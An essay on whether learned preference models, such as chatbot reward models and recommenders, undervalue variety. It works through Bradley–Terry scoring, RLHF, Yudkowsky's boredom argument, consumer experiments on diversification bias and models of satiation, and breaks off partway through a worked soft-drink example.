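# Do learned models of human preference undervalue variety and novelty?

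## What does a preference model learn, and what would undervaluing variety mean?

A preference model is a statistical model that uses people's past choices, ratings or clicks to predict what they will prefer. Chatbot developers use one kind, the reward model, to score possible answers, and then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Streaming services, shops and social networks use another kind to decide which film, product or post to show someone. Both usually score items one at a time. But people often like variety, and a procedure that looks for the best-liked item may keep returning the same one.

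*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a chatbot that is asked for a joke about coffee five times and always answers that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. Raters may well have liked this joke best. Someone may laugh at it the first time but probably won't the fifth, although the joke is no worse. In another example, where liking can hardly matter, a model told to name a US state answered California 95% of the time and Texas nearly all the rest.

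*ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) found that 25 jokes made up about 90% of those ChatGPT produced on request, and the top four made up more than half. *Persona Generators* (2026) found that ordinary prompts for comedy still led to clusters of similar jokes, many of them about skeletons, atoms or a snail that walks into a car dealership. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to raters' preference for familiar text. The cause is disputed, but any explanation has to start from what the models learn.

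### From choices to scores

Few people could write down what they want from a chatbot in a form a computer can optimise, so developers collect judgements of examples instead. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual formats. Most often a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks which is better, sometimes on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A rater may also score a single answer from one to five, or give it a thumbs up or down. Image generators display several pictures and record which one the user picks.

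Developers discard much of this detail before training. Some early projects recorded how strong each preference was on an eight-point scale, then kept only which answer was preferred. With one-to-five ratings, a developer can pair the highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Lambert also points out that the preferred answer is only better than the alternative shown, so both may be good or both may be wrong.

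A recommender learns from behaviour such as clicks, purchases, minutes watched and items skipped. These records are far more plentiful than paid comparisons, but people can only click on what the recommender has shown them, and a click may reflect curiosity as much as liking.

To turn comparisons into scores, most developers of reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a single number, here written s, and assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their two numbers:

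P(A preferred to B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

Suppose that 100 raters compare the mugging joke with a joke about espresso, and 60 choose the mugging joke. Another 100 compare it with a joke about a latte in therapy, and 75 choose the mugging joke. Scores of 1.10 for the mugging joke, 0.69 for the espresso joke and 0 for the latte joke fit these results, because a gap of 0.41 gives the higher-scoring joke a 60% chance of being chosen and a gap of 1.10 gives it a 75% chance. The scores also predict that the espresso joke would beat the latte joke about 67% of the time, although nobody has compared those two. Adding ten to all three scores would change none of these percentages, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of how good an answer is.

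In a real reward model, a neural network takes the prompt and answer as input and outputs a score, so it can also score answers that no rater has seen. Training raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones. According to the course slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, the size of each adjustment is the difference between the actual and predicted results, so surprising results change the scores most.

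The formula doesn't represent why 40 raters chose the espresso joke. Lambert gives the standard reading, in which each item has a fixed underlying strength and people's choices are a "noisy reflection" of it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, using about an hour of human feedback comparing short video clips. They also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is plainly better, so even a vastly superior clip has a predicted win rate of at most 95%.

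Error is a sensible assumption for backflips, but for jokes the same 60 to 40 split could arise in different ways. Every rater might be close to indifferent and choose almost at random. Or 60 raters might firmly prefer the mugging joke while the other 40 firmly prefer the espresso joke. Or most raters might enjoy both and choose whichever they have heard less recently. The fitted gap is 0.41 in each case, so a developer who has only the scores cannot tell whether raters are indifferent, disagree with each other, or want a change.

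### From scores to outputs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known account of how a reward model shapes a chatbot. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The developers began with GPT-3, a base model, which means it was trained only to predict the next word of web text. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 40 contractors wrote example answers and the developers trained the model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the developers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable. The standard version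 of this last stage includes a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model.

The procedure worked very well by its own measure. Raters preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and raters who had supplied no training data agreed at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues describe the model as fitted to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" in general. They also note that inputs on which people disagree need more study. Such inputs may be common, since more than half of the prompts for the reward model asked for a piece of writing (45.6%) or brainstorming (11.2%), and these requests have many acceptable answers.

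Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. An answer's score is implicit in how much more probable the language model now makes it than the reference model did. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain that DPO thereby avoids the mistakes a reward model makes on unfamiliar answers but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. DPO therefore still gives each answer a single score. Developers today run many rounds of training, often with AI judges in place of some human raters and with automatic checks for mathematics and code, where answers are right or wrong and taste hardly matters.

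A recommender turns scores into output more directly. Its scoring model predicts how likely one person is to click on, buy or spend a long time watching each of perhaps thousands of items. The program combines these predictions into one number per item, sorts the items and fills the screen from the top. If someone has watched five cooking videos to the end, the ten highest-scoring items may all be cooking videos. The predictions for all ten can be correct and the page can still be poor, because the model scores each item separately and doesn't score the page as a whole.

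### Variety, heterogeneity and novelty

Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that language model researchers use "diversity" to mean different things because they seldom say what a given task is for. For preference models, three meanings need separate names. Variety is how much the items one person receives differ from each other, within a set or over time. Heterogeneity is how much tastes differ between people. Novelty is how unfamiliar a single item is to the person, or how different it is from anything that already exists.

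A system can do well on one of these and badly on another, as some simple cases show.

| What the system does | Variety for one person | Heterogeneity between people | Novelty of the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays each listener that listener's favourite song all day | None | Respected | None |
| Sends everyone the same mixed playlist of old hits | Good | Ignored | Little |
| Tells every user the same newly written joke at every request | None | Ignored | High at first hearing |
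| Rotates each listener's own favourites | Good | Respected | None |

The distinction matters for remedies because personalisation addresses heterogeneity, and a service that personalises very well may give each user less variety than before. Dhingra similarly notes that a chatbot should respond differently to different users, but each user expects it to stay consistent with the preferences it has already learned. In recommendation, there is also a trade-off between fitting a user's tastes closely and letting them come across something new.

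More variety is not always better. A question about the capital of France has one answer, and a chatbot that varied it would be wrong. Dhingra gives the harder case of a patient who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. A good reply covers a range of treatments, from medicines to therapy, but the facts about drug interactions and safe doses stay the same each time the patient asks. A fair test of whether a model undervalues variety therefore needs requests that have several about equally good answers.

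### Undervalued by what standard?

A model undervalues variety if it leads to less variety than people want. There are several ways to establish what people want, and they can give different answers.

A woman who uses a streaming service most evenings might, in the moment, choose the crime series she already knows and start another episode whenever the service offers one. Her enjoyment during the experience might not match those choices, because her attention has begun to wander by the fourth episode. Her later evaluation might differ again if, at the end of the month, the only evening she remembers with pleasure is the one she spent watching a documentary. Her considered judgement about how to spend her evenings might be that she wants more foreign films, even though she knows the crime series will tempt her when the time comes.

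A recommender trained on her clicks would recommend crime series to her. That is correct by the standard of momentary choice, but it gives her too little variety by the other three. Consumer research has also found that people sometimes choose more variety than they go on to enjoy, and a model that copied those choices would supply too much.

Comparisons by hired raters fit none of these standards neatly. The rater makes a choice in the moment, but usually on behalf of somebody else, and does not have to live with the answer afterwards. The usual test of a reward model has the same limit. Developers hold back some comparisons from training and check how many the model predicts correctly. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends that they also examine how the system behaves once it has trained on the scores. That is sound advice here, because a reward model could predict every held-back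 comparison between two coffee jokes and still provide no information about how someone would react to hearing either joke for the fifth time.

### Boredom as a human value

Writers on AI alignment raised a much more general form of this concern long before chatbots were in common use. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) argues that human value has many parts and that losing just one could make the future worthless. His leading example is boredom. He writes that a mind with almost everything people value except their dislike of repetition would settle on a single highly optimised experience and replay it until the end of time. He argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored, even though boredom is useful because it drives a creature to look for something better. That usefulness justifies only a limited amount of looking. An agent that maximises some goal will explore for as long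 as exploring improves its results, then repeat the best option it has found. Humans want a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake because evolution turned a useful habit into an end in itself, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect other minds to share that end.

We can check the step about exploration with a small example. A diner with a thousand dinners ahead and twenty restaurants in town should try each restaurant a few times. After that, trying somewhere other than their favorite will probably mean a worse meal. If the diner never tires of a dish, they should eat the remaining nine hundred or so dinners at that favorite restaurant.

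The chatbot with one coffee joke resembles this diner because its training rewards high-scoring answers, and repetition doesn't lower the score. The resemblance is limited, because a language model starts from an enormous range of human writing and the KL penalty keeps it near that starting point. The data may also reflect some boredom in the raters, for example when one has already read the same joke six times that morning. Yudkowsky describes what would happen if boredom were missing, but we need evidence to know how much of it is missing from models that learn from people.

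A companion post, *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), discusses what should count as "the same thing". Yudkowsky argues that playing one level of a video game for ever is repetitive even if the colours of the pixels change slightly each time. He exempts from boredom the lowest-level processes, such as breathing, and the highest-level ones, such as changing one's beliefs in response to evidence. He thinks people should seek novelty in the activities between those levels, where there is still something to learn. Superficial changes like those to the pixels can also distort measurements of variety. Many of ChatGPT's jokes in 2023 were minor rewordings of the ones it told most often, and counting distinct strings would have treated these as variety.

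Readers objected at the time. In the comment thread *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one reader questioned the claim that most possible minds would stop exploring, because evolution might more easily produce a creature that explores forever than one that explores for a while and then stops. This objection is somewhat persuasive against a claim about alien species, but less so against one about commercial software, which developers train towards a chosen target. A comment on *In Praise of Boredom* raises a harder problem for designers of recommender systems. The commenter wrote that plenty of people have a lot of fun playing the same racing game thousands of times or bowling every week, and that it would be a waste to press ever newer and more complex games on them.

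## Do people want as much variety as they choose?

Many people seem to overestimate how much variety they will want, though some, such as those who bowl every week, may know their own tastes very well. In experiments since 1990, people who chose several snacks or songs in advance often picked a more varied set than they wanted when the time came to eat or listen. So some of the demand for variety in a preference model's data may come from people mispredicting what they will want, but researchers still disagree about how much.

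### Why people seek variety

A family may regularly buy two brands of cereal because the parents like one and the children like the other, even if nobody in the family cares for variety. McAlister and Pessemier's review *Variety Seeking Behavior* (1982) distinguishes this kind of switching, which results from other needs or from changes in what is on sale, from switching that people enjoy for its own sake, though the two can look identical in shopping records.

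*Consumer Variety-Seeking Among Goods and Services* (Kahn, 1995) reviewed the burst of marketing research that followed and grouped the reasons for seeking variety into three categories: satiation and the need for stimulation, the shopper's surroundings, and uncertainty about future taste.

Satiation means enjoying something less after recently consuming it or similar things. Someone who ate curry last night will probably enjoy it less tonight, but the appetite comes back, so satiation leads people to rotate among dishes they already know. The need for stimulation can lead a bored diner to order a dish they have never heard of, even if they aren't tired of curry. This reflects a taste for novelty more than for variety.

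Uncertainty about future tastes is one reason to choose variety in advance. A shopper who buys a week's yogurt on Monday can't be sure which flavour will appeal on Thursday, and buying several makes it more likely that one of them will. The shopper may also discover a flavour better than the usual one.

*Uncertainty of Artificial Intelligence Assistant*, which examines how different kinds of AI assistant affect shoppers' variety seeking, lists self-presentation as another motive for seeking variety, because people vary their choices more in public than in private. It also lists the wish for better memories and for a sense of control. A diner who orders something different every time to seem adventurous may get what they wanted, even if the usual dish would have tasted better.

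Whatever their motive, people usually choose a mix. In *Neural Mechanisms of Choice Diversification*, participants filled 1,435 baskets with three products each. Only 19.6% of the baskets held three of the same item, while 47.2% held two kinds and 33.2% held three kinds. The researchers tested for satiation by checking whether people accepted a well-liked product less often when the basket already contained one. People fill a basket before they eat anything from it, so this kind of satiation is a forecast and can be wrong.

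### Three snacks, together or one at a time

In *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior* (1990), Simonson had people choose three snacks to eat on three separate days, either all in advance or one on each day. Of those who chose in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who chose day by day. Simonson attributed the difference to uncertainty about future preferences and a wish to simplify the decision. Simonson and Winer later found a similar pattern in families' yogurt purchases. The more a family bought at once, the more it mixed flavours, and large purchases often included unusual flavours that it never bought singly.

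Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, suspected that the people who chose in advance were making a mistake. They repeated the experiment with 378 students in 16 weekly university classes, offering six snacks, including Snickers bars, peanuts and tortilla chips. They also added groups to test explanations other than a mistake.

| How the students chose | One kind | Two kinds | Three kinds | Average number of kinds |
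|---|---|---|---|---|
| One snack each week | 46% | 46% | 8% | 1.61 |
| One each week, with reminders of earlier choices | 50% | 34% | 16% | 1.66 |
| First snack chosen, the other two predicted | 38% | 31% | 31% | 1.94 |
| All three in the first week | 18% | 38% | 45% | 2.27 |
| All three, after tasting samples | 17% | 38% | 46% | 2.29 |
| All three, with samples to follow | 20% | 45% | 34% | 2.14 |

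Tasting the snacks first didn't reduce the mixing, as it should have if students mixed snacks because they didn't know which they would like. Any effect of promising free samples was too small to distinguish from chance, though the promise should have reduced mixing if students wanted to learn about the snacks. Reminding the students who chose weekly what they had eaten before made almost no difference, so it seems unlikely that they wanted variety too but forgot their earlier choices.

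The tasting test doesn't remove uncertainty about future cravings, though. A student who samples peanuts learns how they taste, but not whether she will feel like eating them in two weeks, and this second uncertainty is the one that worries a shopper buying a week's yogurt.

The students' later answers are better evidence of a mistake. In the second and third weeks, Read and Loewenstein asked those who had ordered in advance whether they would now prefer a different snack, and made clear that they couldn't switch. Of the 84 who gave complete answers, 37 changed their minds at least once, and 31 of them moved towards less variety. The average number of different snacks per student fell from 2.09 to 1.80. Six snacks were on offer, so random changes of mind would more often have increased variety.

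Read and Loewenstein propose two mechanisms. One is time contraction, in which people who plan ahead treat a long gap between helpings as if it were short, so they expect to be tired of a snack that they will in fact be ready to eat again. Suppose a student likes Snickers best and peanuts second. She orders Snickers for the first week, peanuts for the second because she expects to still be tired of Snickers, and Snickers again for the third. Two Snickers and one packet of peanuts can go in three orders, so chance would produce this pattern about a third of the time. Among students who chose two kinds of snack, 65% of those who ordered in advance used this pattern, compared with 28% of those who chose weekly.

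In a further test, Read and Loewenstein varied the gap between snacks, asking 122 graduate students to imagine eating one a day for three days, and also one a week for three weeks. Students who answered the weekly question first chose about as many kinds for the weeks (2.17) as for the days (2.22). Students who answered the daily question first chose 2.32 kinds for the days but only 1.90 for the weeks. People evidently know that a week is long enough to recover an appetite for the same snack, but don't apply that knowledge until something draws their attention to the gap.

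Some of the evidence for time contraction is less clear. When 61 undergraduates chose real snacks, those who had first thought about daily snacks again chose less variety for the weekly ones (2.00 kinds against 2.29), but a difference of that size could easily be chance. In the main experiment, students who first imagined eating all three snacks at once then ordered slightly more variety for the weekly classes, although Read and Loewenstein had predicted less. Read and Loewenstein suggest that the students stayed too close to their first answer, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

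The other mechanism is choice bracketing. People who face several choices as a package tend to balance the package, whereas people who face the same choices one at a time just take the best each time. This mechanism doesn't depend on expected boredom. Read and Loewenstein tested it on Halloween in 1993 at two neighbouring houses, using large stacks of Three Musketeers and Milky Way bars. Thirteen trick-or-treaters could take any two sweets at one house, and 25 took one at each house, less than a minute apart. All 13 children who chose two at once took one of each, compared with 12 of the 25 who chose at separate houses.

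Both groups got two sweets to eat whenever they liked, so the difference must come from how the choice was divided. It is harder to say that either group chose badly. A child who tossed a coin at each door would get two different sweets half the time, almost exactly as often as the second group did. The two bars are very similar, and a child with no preference between them loses nothing by taking one of each.

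Choice bracketing as a general phenomenon has replicated well. In *Choice Bracketing revisited*, Wong and Feldman (2025) repeated seven of the 18 studies in a 1999 review by Read and colleagues, testing 896 Americans online after a journal had approved their plan. Six replicated. In one, people scheduled pleasant and unpleasant activities over two weekends and mixed the two more when they planned everything together. Wong and Feldman left out the experiments on snacks, yogurt and Halloween sweets, which they classed as field experiments.

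### When a mixed stock makes sense

If choosing in advance is a mistake, people should enjoy the results less. *Which Is Better* (Read, Antonides and colleagues, 2001) tested this with pairs of audio tracks played one after the other. Participants liked the less varied pairs most, but those who chose both tracks at once were more likely to pick a varied pair. A second experiment replaced the music with gambles, which can be judged by their average payout as well as by taste. People who chose all their gambles at once took far more of the low-paying ones than people who chose one at a time, and enjoyed their gambles less.

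Simonson's original explanation has defenders all the same. Fox, Norman and Semple (2018), in *Choosing an n-Pack of Substitutable Products*, work out the value of a mixed pack to someone whose tastes vary from day to day and who can pick from the pack according to mood. Let n be the number of items in the pack, k₁, k₂ and so on the number of each kind, and U₁, U₂ and so on the average appeal of each kind. The value of the pack is

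V = ln(n!) − ln(k₁!) − ln(k₂!) − … + k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + …

The terms with U add up the average appeal of everything in the pack. The logarithms at the front measure flexibility, because together they equal the logarithm of the number of different orders in which the owner could eat the contents. Three strawberry yogurts allow only one order, which adds ln(1), or zero. Two strawberry and one vanilla allow three orders, which adds ln(3), or about 1.10.

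The owner should therefore swap one strawberry for a vanilla whenever strawberry's average lead is less than 1.10. For two options, this model gives the same choice probabilities as the Bradley–Terry model, so a lead of 1.10 again means strawberry is chosen 75% of the time. Someone who picks strawberry seven days out of ten should still keep a vanilla in the fridge, even if they never tire of strawberry.

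Fox and Semple (2024), in *Testing a Theory of Strategic Multi-Product Choice*, compared this kind of model with data from a large choice experiment, two smaller experiments that followed people over time, and households' yogurt purchases. They conclude that people stock and consume products much as the theory recommends, and that diversification bias does not fit the data. Their theory also predicts that slow consumers buy more variety than fast ones. Satiation would suggest the opposite, because fast consumers have less time to recover their appetite. The yogurt purchases supported the theory's prediction.

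This is a good reason to keep a mixed fridge, but it doesn't apply to the snack experiments. Read and Loewenstein's students had to name a snack for each date and received that snack whatever their mood. Variety therefore gave them no flexibility, and unless they grew tired of their favourite, the best plan was to order it all three times. The students may have followed a habit that makes sense when shopping but didn't help them here. If so, both sides are right about their own data, and the diversification bias is a smaller problem at home than in experiments.

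### Enjoyed at the time or remembered afterwards

People can also choose variety for the sake of the memory. *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety* (Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman, 1999) reports several experiments in which people switched to options they liked less, and enjoyed them less than they would have enjoyed repeating a favourite. Ratner and colleagues found no sign that a mediocre song made the next good one sound better. But when people looked back, they rated the varied sequences more highly, even though they had enjoyed them less at the time.

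In one of the experiments, people often chose songs other than their favourite. Each of 59 participants rated 12 popular songs, then made 20 choices of a song to hear, ten from a set of three songs and ten from the same set with three disliked songs added. Participants chose the best song available 49.9% of the time from three songs and only 35.3% of the time from six, although the experimenters had expected everyone to ignore the added songs.

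In *A Variety of Effects*, Brown and Feinberg (2004) reanalysed these data and came to a more favourable conclusion about variety. They argue that comparing average ratings confuses the effect of choosing worse songs from larger sets with any effect the set had on how much people enjoyed a given song. To separate these effects, they fitted one equation for which song people chose and another for how much people liked it, and allowed the two to be related. Among songs with the same earlier rating, those picked from six songs scored about 12 points higher out of 100 than those picked from three. Hearing a song repeatedly lowered its rating, as satiation would predict, but made people more likely to choose it again.

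Twelve points is a large effect. But "variety" here means the number of songs on offer, and someone could choose from six songs and still play the same one ten times. The result suggests that people enjoy a song more when they have turned down more alternatives, which doesn't imply that they enjoy a mixed playlist more. The estimate also depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Set size and whether a song was the favourite appear in both equations, so it is hard to separate their effects on choosing from their effects on liking. Brown and Feinberg say that their analysis does not contradict the original findings, and offer it as a possible reason why people remember variety fondly.

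Whether people's remembered enjoyment should count is a question of values as much as evidence. Someone planning a holiday may reasonably accept a slightly less pleasant week in return for better memories. This reason is weak for background music at work, which people soon forget.

### How long the gap has to be

People do tire of things they like. In another of Ratner and colleagues' experiments, participants heard a 45-second clip of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession. They enjoyed it at first, but much less after the sixth time. The snack experiments, by contrast, left days or a week between helpings.

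Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011), in *Is variety the spice of life?*, varied the gap between songs to see whether it could explain the difference. They asked 106 people to pick their three favourite songs from a list of 21. In half the conditions, people heard only their top song, played nine times, and in the other half they heard a random mixture of all three. The songs played either back to back or with a one-minute pause between them. People enjoyed the mixture more when there were no pauses, but the single favourite more when there were. Ratings during the session and ratings afterwards agreed, so the tendency Ratner and colleagues found, to remember variety as more enjoyable than it was, doesn't always appear.

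In a second experiment, 70 students compiled a programme of ten pieces of classical music from a library of nine. When there were two-minute breaks between the pieces, students who chose everything beforehand picked more variety and enjoyed the music less than those who chose each piece just before hearing it. Neither difference appeared when the music ran continuously, and those who chose in advance then predicted their own wishes quite well. Read and colleagues' participants chose too much variety even though they heard their two audio tracks consecutively, but this may have been because two tracks give hardly any time to get bored.

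A third experiment used slideshows of 16 views chosen from 12 photographs of beaches, with gaps of up to 90 seconds. People who chose in advance picked the same amount of variety whatever the gap, while people who chose as they went along picked less as the gaps grew longer, though the statistical evidence for this difference was weak. Those who chose as they went along enjoyed the slideshow much more (1.34 on a scale from −4 to 4, against −0.06). The difference in variety seems too small to explain this, since they saw an average of 9.06 different photographs, against 9.63 for those who chose in advance. Choosing at the last moment also lets people follow their mood, as Fox and colleagues' shoppers do, and may be more fun.

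A minute is unlikely to be enough for everything. Galak and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which people ate pasta with curried meat sauce once a week for ten weeks and still grew tired of it. They also point out that someone who has coffee every morning probably wouldn't add tea or juice when choosing drinks for the next four Mondays. Repetition can even increase liking. Kahneman and Snell had people eat yogurt while listening to the same piece of music every day for a week. The participants predicted that they would come to like both much less, but by the seventh day they liked the yogurt more than at the start, and the music had lost less of its appeal than they expected.

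*Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) found the same error in larger activities, in seven studies with 3,356 participants. People visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then did it again, while others predicted how much they would enjoy a second time. The predictions were too low, even where enjoyment did fall. People who return to a museum notice things they missed, and the error was larger for more complex material, which has more left to discover. Chicago Booth, the business school where O'Brien works, explains that people who imagine a repeat replay the original in their minds. In the last two studies, participants gave something up to avoid a repeat that they would have enjoyed at least as much as the new alternative.

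O'Brien's finding complicates the choice between variety and repetition, because even a second visit to a rich exhibition includes some novelty. The finding probably applies less to a coffee joke, which offers very little new on a second hearing.

### One person, several answers

A person's apparent demand for variety also changes with circumstances that should hardly matter. In *Does Time of Day Affect Variety-Seeking?*, Gullo and colleagues (2018) found that it changes with the time of day. According to a Marketing Science Institute summary, *Variety-Seeking and Time of Day*, data on millions of supermarket purchases show that the same household buys less variety in the morning than in the evening. An older pair of American experiments had found the reverse. A 2025 replication by Trinh, listed in FORRT's online atlas of replications under *Variety-Seeking and Time of Day*, found that variety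 seeking rises from morning to afternoon, consistent with Gullo and colleagues.

How a shop packages its goods also affects how much variety people choose, though researchers have disagreed about the direction. Early work suggested that people choose more variety when they build a bundle item by item than when they pick a ready-made one. *Bundle Selection and Variety Seeking* points to the number of ways to make each bundle. Suppose a florist sells bouquets of two flowers, each a rose or a tulip. A customer who picks flower by flower can do so in four ways, and two of them (rose then tulip, or tulip then rose) give a mixed bouquet. A customer who picks from the finished bouquets sees three, of which one is mixed. A customer with no taste for variety who chooses at random would therefore get a mixed bouquet half the time in the first case and a third of the time in the second. Pfeifer and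 Schreiner (2024), whose replication is in the same atlas under *The Offer Framing Effect*, found a stronger preference for variety when people chose ready-made bundles, the opposite of the early result.

The way options are grouped may also affect what people choose. *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), in which PCI Registered Reports approves a plan for a replication, describes an influential 2005 finding that people spread their choices over whatever categories they see. At a buffet, they might divide their plates between cooked and uncooked food, then spread their choices again within each category. The effect does not appear reliably when people take sweets from bowls.

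Even when the packaging stayed the same, Read and Loewenstein's students took an average of 1.6 kinds of snack when they chose each week, predicted that they would take about 1.9, and ordered 2.3 when they chose everything at once. Read and Loewenstein give the example of a woman who prefers oranges to candy bars but would rather have one of each than two oranges. If she has two oranges and thinks about them as a pair, she will pay a little to swap one for a candy bar. If she then thinks about the candy bar alone, she will pay a little to swap it back. Real people would remember the first swap and soon stop paying, but the example shows how the same tastes can lead to inconsistent choices.

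A preference model learns whatever taste for variety its data show. On a streaming service, the watch lists people fill in advance would probably show a stronger taste for variety than what they play each night. Ratner and colleagues' results suggest that a survey at the end of the month might too.

Nightly plays are not always a better guide to what people want than watch lists. For scheduled snacks, choices made one at a time are about right, since people who had ordered in advance later wanted less variety. But for songs played back to back, or a fridge that its owner can choose from freely, the demand for variety seems to reflect real taste or good planning. Choosing one at a time can also lead to errors. Read and Loewenstein note that a smoker can justify any single cigarette more easily than a policy of smoking, and that nutritionists recommend a varied diet. Someone who decides on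 dinner each evening may eat pasta all week and be worse off than if they had followed the menu they wrote on Sunday.

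## Can a score for single items represent a taste for variety?

A fixed score can represent how much someone likes pizza, but not that they would like it less the day after eating it. If a meal service adds up such scores to plan a week of dinners, the highest-scoring plan will always be to serve the person's favourite dish all seven nights.

### Why fixed scores fail

Suppose someone gets 10 points of enjoyment from pizza and 8 from curry, and either dish loses 4 points if they ate it the day before.

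| Menu for four days | Enjoyment each day | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza and curry in turn | 10, 8, 10, 8 | 36 |
| Pizza every day | 10, 6, 6, 6 | 28 |
| Curry every day | 8, 4, 4, 4 | 20 |

This person will alternate. The day after pizza, curry offers 8 points against 6, and the day after curry, pizza offers 10 against 4.

Value is additive if each item contributes a fixed amount to the total, whatever else the person has had. Additive scores can't represent the preferences of someone who would rather have one pizza and one curry than two of either. Preferring the mixed menu to two pizzas means curry must score higher than pizza, because the two menus differ only in swapping a pizza for a curry. By the same reasoning, preferring the mixed menu to two curries means pizza must score higher, which is a contradiction. The closest additive scores can come is to score the dishes equally, which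 makes all three menus tie.

Value is history-dependent if an item's contribution can change with what came before. Writing v(x | h) for the value of item x after history h, the total is

V = v(x₁) + v(x₂ | x₁) + v(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

Here v(pizza | curry yesterday) is 10 and v(pizza | pizza yesterday) is 6. The history can include timing, which matters because people who heard their favourite song repeated with pauses between plays enjoyed it more than a mixture of songs.

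When items arrive together, as on a page of recommendations, their order may not matter, and it is enough to give each set of items a value f. The usual way to describe diminishing returns over a set is submodularity. A function f is submodular if, whenever set B contains everything in set A and x is in neither,

f(A with x added) − f(A) ≥ f(B with x added) − f(B)

With diminishing returns, an item adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that includes the small one. Suppose two lasagne recipes are worth 10 and 9 on their own and a dal recipe is worth 8, but the second lasagne adds only 3 to a page that already shows the first. The two lasagnes together are worth 13, while the better lasagne and the dal are worth 18. A system that adds the individual scores would value the two lasagnes at 19 and put them on the page.

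A submodular function can represent a taste for variety, but it doesn't have to, because additive values also satisfy the defining inequality, with the two sides equal. It also can't represent an item that becomes more valuable alongside another, such as wine with cheese.

### One split, three explanations

A preference model that ignores the order of choices would learn only that the alternating diner picks pizza half the time. A Bradley–Terry model would give the two dishes equal scores and treat each choice as random. But the diner likes pizza more, and anyone who knew yesterday's dinner could predict today's.

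A meal service that relied on these scores would do badly. If it chose by coin toss each day, the diner would get an average of 30 points over four days, compared with 36 from alternating. If the data happened to contain one more curry than pizza, curry would score slightly higher, and a service that always sent the top-scoring dish would send curry every day, giving the diner 20 points over the same four days.

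Ratings can also mislead when they never cover repeated meals. The diner never eats the same dish two days running, and rates every pizza 10 and every curry 8. A model could predict all of these ratings perfectly, recommend pizza every day and forecast 40 points over four days, when the diner would get 28.

An even split between pizza and curry can also come from people who want quite different things.

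| Who made the choices | Typical orders | How often a person repeats yesterday's dish | What would suit them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indifferent person, choosing at random | Pizza, curry, curry, pizza | 50% | Either dish |
| One person who alternates | Pizza, curry, pizza, curry | Never | Each dish in turn |
| Two equal groups with opposite fixed tastes | All pizza, or all curry | Always | Each group's own favourite |

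If the data show who made each choice, the two groups are easy to spot, because some customers order only pizza and others only curry. Knowing who made each choice is less help in distinguishing an indifferent person from one who alternates, since both order each dish about half the time. Exact counts help a little, because over four days the alternating diner always orders two of each, while someone choosing at random does so 37.5% of the time. The sequence of one person's choices is much better evidence, because after a week or two it will be obvious whether they ever order the same dish two days in a row.

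Knowing the order of choices doesn't help much without knowing who made each one. In a single list of many customers' meals, one person's pizza may be followed by a stranger's curry. Comparisons for reward models often lack both the order and the person's identity, because each record holds only a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. A developer with such data can't tell the three cases apart.

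### What soft drinks taught marketing researchers

Marketing researchers encountered this problem in the 1970s. In a 1972 experiment that controlled for prices and circumstances, Bass, Pessemier and Lehmann found that people chose the soft drink they had named as their favourite only about half the time. McAlister (1981), in *A Dynamic Attribute Satiation Model of Variety Seeking Behavior*, reports that they attributed the other half to "a stochastic component of choice which arises because of variety seeking". In 1974, Bass built a general theory on this idea, in which a person's preferences determine how often they choose each brand in the long run, but a "stochastic element in the brain" determines any particular choice.

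Bass therefore treated variety as noise in his equations, although he and his colleagues had named it as the cause. That may be good enough for forecasting a brand's total sales, but it doesn't help in deciding what to offer someone who had a Coke an hour ago.

McAlister proposed that much of the switching was predictable. In her model, people tire of attributes such as sweetness or caffeine, and of a drink only because of the attributes it contains. Each attribute has an inventory, which is the amount left over from earlier drinks. The value of drink k is

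value of k = −[w₁(I₁ + xₖ₁ − x*₁)² + w₂(I₂ + xₖ₂ − x*₂)² + …]

For each attribute, I is the current inventory, xₖ is the amount in drink k, x* is the person's ideal level and w is how much the attribute matters to them. The best possible value is zero, which a drink reaches if it brings every inventory exactly to its ideal level. Inventories run down over time:

I today = λ × (I yesterday + amount consumed yesterday)

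The retention factor λ lies between 0 and 1, and McAlister set it to one half for everyone.

For example, someone might care only about caffeine, with an ideal level of 10 and a weight of 1. In McAlister's illustration, Coke has 9 units of caffeine and 7-Up has none.

| Day | Caffeine left over | Value of Coke | Value of 7-Up | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | −1.0 | −100.0 | Coke |
| Tuesday | 4.5 | −12.3 | −30.3 | Coke |
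| Wednesday | 6.8 | −33.1 | −10.6 | 7-Up |
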